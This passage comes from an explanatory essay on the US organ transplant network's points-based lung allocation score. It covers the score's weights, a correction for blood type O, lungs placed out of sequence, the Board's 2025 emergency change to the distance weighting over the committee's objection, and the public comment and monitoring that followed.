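| Blood type that is hard to match | 5% | 4.72% |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5% | 4.72% |
| Height that is hard to match | 5% | 4.72% |
| Placement efficiency (nearness to the donor) | 10% | 15% |

Each attribute also has its own scale. At the launch, the points for urgency were

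points = 25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

where d is the patient's expected survival over the next year without a transplant, in days. A patient expected to live all year gets no points, one expected to live half the year gets about 4, and only someone close to death approaches 25. Points for survival after a transplant rise in a straight line instead. The two attributes have equal weights, but the urgency scale keeps most of its points for patients in immediate danger, which is a further decision about values.

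According to the New York Cardiothoracic Transplant Consortium's public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, nearly 200 clinicians, patients and administrators helped develop the score over two years. The consortium mentions prioritisation exercises and modelling with researchers at MIT. It adds that the lung committee chose a 10% weight for placement efficiency because simulations had shown that a low weight reduced deaths among the sickest patients. The committee therefore relied on predicted results as well as people's stated priorities when it decided how much distance should count. The round weights also suggest that it treated the AHP answers as advice, since AHP rarely produces round numbers. The consortium was arguing against the later change, so it had a reason to stress how careful the original process had been.

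### What followed the launch

The score took effect on 9 March 2023, and the early results were good. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* lists a lower death rate on the waiting list, unchanged survival six months after transplant, and no noticeable trends by the size or location of transplant centres. Children's death rate stayed about the same. Fewer than ten past living donors joined the list, and all of them received lungs. Because there were so few, the 5 points they were given hardly disadvantaged other patients.

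Blood type caused more problems. Patients with type O can take only type O lungs, but patients of any type can take those lungs, so type O patients compete with everyone for them. On 27 September 2023, OPTN changed the scale for blood type but kept its weight at 5%. The new scale gave type O patients all 5 points, type B 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB none. Transplant rates for type O patients rose after the change.

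The lung committee's minutes for 14 October 2025 (OPTN, 2025) compare the two years after this correction with the two years before the launch. Deaths on the waiting list had fallen significantly for patients with types O and B, and patients of every blood type were getting transplants faster. But transplant rates had risen more for the other types than for type O, so the gap was still wider than before the launch. Whether the score had been good for type O patients therefore depends on whether they are compared with earlier type O patients or with the other people on the list.

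The people who compared attributes in the original exercise could hardly have foreseen this. They could say how much a hard-to-match blood type should count, but not how many points would give type O patients the same chance as everyone else. To find out, the committee simulated weights on blood type from 0% to 50%, with 15 runs for each policy. Raising the weight narrowed the gap but did not close it, while total deaths and travel distances stayed about the same. The committee planned to propose a change based on these results.

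None of these before-and-after comparisons isolates the effect of the score. The two years before the launch included part of the COVID-19 pandemic, and hospitals' use of outside surgical teams and lung-preservation devices may also have changed. OPTN then altered the score's blood type scale less than seven months after the launch. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a 2026 review, concludes that access seems to have improved for women, short patients and some patients with many antibodies. It also notes that lungs were travelling further and that procurement organisations were placing more of them out of sequence.

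### Lungs placed out of sequence

The score ranks patients, and the local organ procurement organisation is supposed to offer the lungs in that order. According to the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, about 15% of lungs went to patients out of sequence in 2024.

Time pressure is the usual explanation. OPTN (2025) reports in the committee's minutes for 30 October that the median number of transplant programmes among the first 25 places on a list rose from about 8 to 15 after the launch. A procurement organisation may have to wait an hour for the first reply and half an hour for each one after that, so reaching the 20th place can take more than 11 hours. Meanwhile the donor's family is waiting and the hospital needs its operating theatre, so it is tempting to call a centre that usually accepts.

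HRSA had good reason to worry, because if about one lung in seven bypasses the ranking, the community's weights do not determine who receives those lungs. The practice may also widen the blood type gap, since type O patients received 87% of type O donors' lungs when staff followed the list and 78% when they did not. HRSA's representatives told the committee that compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new policy had changed allocation most, and much less in the West. This regional pattern is better evidence than timing alone that the policy contributed to the fall in compliance.

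Committee members doubted that the score was the main cause of out-of-sequence placements, most of which happened near the top of the list, before staff had contacted many programmes. A few procurement organisations accounted for most of them. One organisation's representative said it had placed only five lungs out of sequence that year, four because the family or hospital had run out of time and one because a centre had declined late. Members preferred to let staff make offers in batches and to deal with individual organisations that often skipped the list. They had already approved several measures to speed up offers, some of which still awaited clearance from another part of the federal government.

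### The emergency vote

Pressure to act had been building since the summer. OPTN had been preparing similar scores for other organs, but this work had stopped. Lynch (2025), who heads HRSA's organ transplant branch, gave limited money and more urgent safety problems as the main reasons in a memo of 2 September, *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets*. Lynch also wrote that OPTN would have to submit a plan for out-of-sequence lung placement if it wanted to resume the work. The Board therefore had reasons beyond lungs to change the lung policy.

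In October HRSA presented its analysis linking the rise in out-of-sequence placement to the 2023 policy. On 16 October the Board told the committee to make lung allocation simpler before doing anything more about blood type. The first simulations suggested that giving more weight to nearness would shorten journeys but would probably increase deaths on the waiting list and reduce access for type O patients. The committee said it would oppose any change expected to raise deaths.

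The Board wanted a proposal by 20 November. According to the minutes for 13 November (OPTN, 2025), the researchers did not have time to test different urgency scales, and could not separate rural from urban centres without first classifying them all. They also could not simulate whether the change would achieve its purpose of getting procurement organisations to follow the list more often, because the model could not predict people's decisions to break the rules.

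Four days later the committee considered four options, which OPTN (2025) describes in its minutes:

| Option | Weight on efficiency | Efficiency points left at 1,000 nautical miles | Simulated programmes in the first 25 places | Simulated deaths on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 50% | 14, down from 16 | Stable |
| 2 | 15% | 25% | 14 | Slightly higher, within the margin of error |
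| 3 | 10% | 25%, with full points for the first 100 miles | 15 | Starting to rise |
| 4 | 10% | No change while monitoring continues | 16 | No change |

All twelve members who voted chose option 4. The vice chair, Dennis Lyu, then asked which other option they would choose if the Board insisted on acting. Nine chose option 2 and three abstained. The first vote, much like a "neither" answer in a survey, keeps the second from being misread as clear support for the change. The committee's chair explained to the Board that its members were uncomfortable with any change.

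On 20 November the Board adopted option 2 by 30 votes to 2. According to its minutes (OPTN, 2025), the modelling was limited and out-of-sequence placement had already fallen almost to its pre-2023 level. Board members questioned whether that fall would last once people felt less closely watched.

### A larger change than five points

The Board's resolution mentions only the rise in the weight from 10% to 15%. OPTN's explanatory paper also describes a new distance scale, which matters more for many patients. The formulas in the old and new policies give these points for nearness:

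| Distance from donor (nautical miles) | Old weight and old scale | New weight with the old scale | New weight and new scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.84 | 13.26 | 13.20 |
| 400 | 8.43 | 12.65 | 12.75 |
| 700 | 7.90 | 11.86 | 8.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.18 | 10.77 | 3.75 |

A patient at 1,000 miles used to get 1.25 points fewer than one at 400 miles. Raising only the weight would have widened the gap to 1.88 points, but the new scale makes it 9. As in the pantry example, changing the scale matters even when the weights stay the same.

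If two patients differ only in distance and urgency, and the one at 400 miles is expected to live all year without a transplant, the patient at 1,000 miles used to come first if their expected survival was below about 275 days. The threshold is now about 102 days. If the two are equally urgent and the donor has type O blood, a type O patient at 1,000 miles used to score 3.75 points more than a type AB patient at 400 miles, and now scores 4.28 points less.

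These examples come from the steepest part of the scale, and the overall results in the simulation changed much less. The median journey shortened by about 100 miles, and transplant rates for type O patients hardly changed. But a small overall change can be a large one for a patient whose few suitable donors are all far away. Lyu had warned before the vote that a steeper scale could move the system back towards the old circles.

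The Board also had to choose which weights to reduce to free up the five points. It cut all the others by one-eighteenth, which kept the ratios among them but took points from urgency, children and biological disadvantage as well as from survival after transplant. At the meeting on 13 November, someone had suggested taking all five points from survival after transplant, because this would probably not affect deaths on the waiting list. The researchers did not simulate that version.

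### The arguments on each side

HRSA argues from the rule of law as much as from efficiency. Its representatives argued that allocation should be orderly, that about 90% of patients on the waiting lists had been passed over, and that legal costs were using up OPTN money that should have gone to patients. They considered the predicted increase in deaths small and uncertain. They also pointed out that a points system is easy to adjust, so OPTN could reverse the change or correct another attribute if the change did harm. In its *May 2026 update* (2026), HRSA says that the new weights support compliance and simplify transplant programmes' work.

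The objection to this case is that nobody had shown the remedy would work. The number of programmes near the top of the list had risen by about seven since 2023, but the simulations predicted a fall of only two. One committee member observed that working through 20 patients at half an hour each takes the same time whether their hospitals are near or far. A committee member also conceded that nobody knew whether being skipped made a patient more likely to die, so the harm from out-of-sequence placement was uncertain too.

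Patient groups objected to the process as well as the weights. On 24 February 2026, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), supported by 17 other organisations, wrote to HRSA and OPTN to ask why they had overridden a unanimous committee and when the public would have a say. The foundation later reported that it had received only an acknowledgement, so it resent the letter through OPTN's formal complaints channel. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation also opposed the change. In a statement quoted by the foundation, it argued that a major change needs rigorous evidence that a problem exists and that the remedy works.

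The Executive Committee's minutes for 13 February show that the new weights were still not in use almost three months after the vote (OPTN, 2026), which made the word "emergency" hard to defend. The weights took effect in May. OPTN then took public comment for about six weeks, from 20 May to 3 July (OPTN, 2026). It could have done so before the weights took effect without delaying them.

The consultation also had faults. The comment page labelled the old weights "current", although a note explained that the changes were already in effect. A website error hid comments sent after 22 May until a Board member noticed, according to the minutes for 5 June (OPTN, 2026). Nearly 350 people had used the Lung Transplant Foundation's template by the time the foundation made its final appeal. Identical letters show that many people care about an issue, but they add few new reasons.

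Other comments did add reasons. The director of a tissue-matching laboratory had found no modelling of patients with many antibodies, who may need lungs from far away because few donors suit them. A group for people with Hermansky-Pudlak syndrome, a rare disease that can destroy the lungs, explained that its members often need platelet transfusions for bleeding, and that the transfusions can produce such antibodies. Three procurement organisations run by LifeLink supported the aim of better compliance and accepted the Board's right to decide, but wanted it to explain why it had rejected the committee's advice. These comments came from both people the change was meant to help and people it might harm.

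As of late November 2026, the Board does not appear to have made a final decision. HRSA's recent headlines mention two other policies that the Board approved on 6 November, but nothing on lungs. Under the resolution, the change expires 12 months after its effective date unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it. If the 12 months began when the new weights came into use, the change lasts until May 2027. But the Executive Committee counted the deadline for public comment from the vote in November 2025, and if the expiry is counted the same way, the change ended on 20 November 2026.

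### Deciding in advance how weights may change

OPTN could have avoided some of this dispute by agreeing on procedures before it needed them. Organisers should simulate the effects of a policy before adopting it, including the effects on the groups with most to lose, and should state the simulation's limits. OPTN's model was based on records that mixed placements made in and out of sequence, so it could estimate travel and deaths but not whether staff would follow a new list.

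Because the computer calculates a fresh score for each donor, OPTN could have run a trial, applying the new scale to donors in some regions first and comparing them with the rest. Without one, its analysts will struggle to explain any further fall in out-of-sequence placement, because HRSA was publicising the problem, procurement organisations were hiring staff and managing their lists better, and OPTN was changing the weights, all within about a year. The monitoring plan treats the nine months of closer attention before May 2026 as a separate period. This will help analysts avoid crediting the new weights with earlier improvements, but it cannot separate the effects of policy and oversight after that date.

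The plan is otherwise thorough about what to measure, with monthly figures and detailed quarterly reports that break down deaths and transplants by age, blood type, height, antibodies, region and other characteristics. It does not specify which results would lead OPTN to reverse the change. Deaths on the waiting list are too rare for a first assessment based on two months of data, which HRSA had suggested might be enough. If 40 patients would normally die or become too ill for a transplant in two months (an invented figure), chance alone could easily move the number by a dozen in either direction, far more than the four extra cases in a 10% increase. OPTN would do better to set a threshold and a longer period in advance, and to watch for earlier signs of harm, such as longer waits for short patients.

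Authority over the weights was also unclear. HRSA's representatives told the committee that they would not dictate its policy, yet the Executive Committee's minutes describe the change as a response to an HRSA directive. Boston families who disliked the school timetable knew which officials to press, whereas lung patients had to work out whether to address the committee, the Board or the agency. A written rule could let the Board override the committee only if it publishes its reasons, and skip prior consultation only when waiting would cause a specified harm.

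The 12-month limit is a good safeguard if everyone knows when it starts. It would be more useful if OPTN also consulted its community again before the final vote. In the original exercise, OPTN asked how much each attribute mattered, and in the comment period it asked what people thought of a finished package. With the monitoring data, it could now ask about results: how much additional risk of death, if any, people would accept for shorter journeys and fewer lungs placed out of sequence, and which patients should bear that risk.
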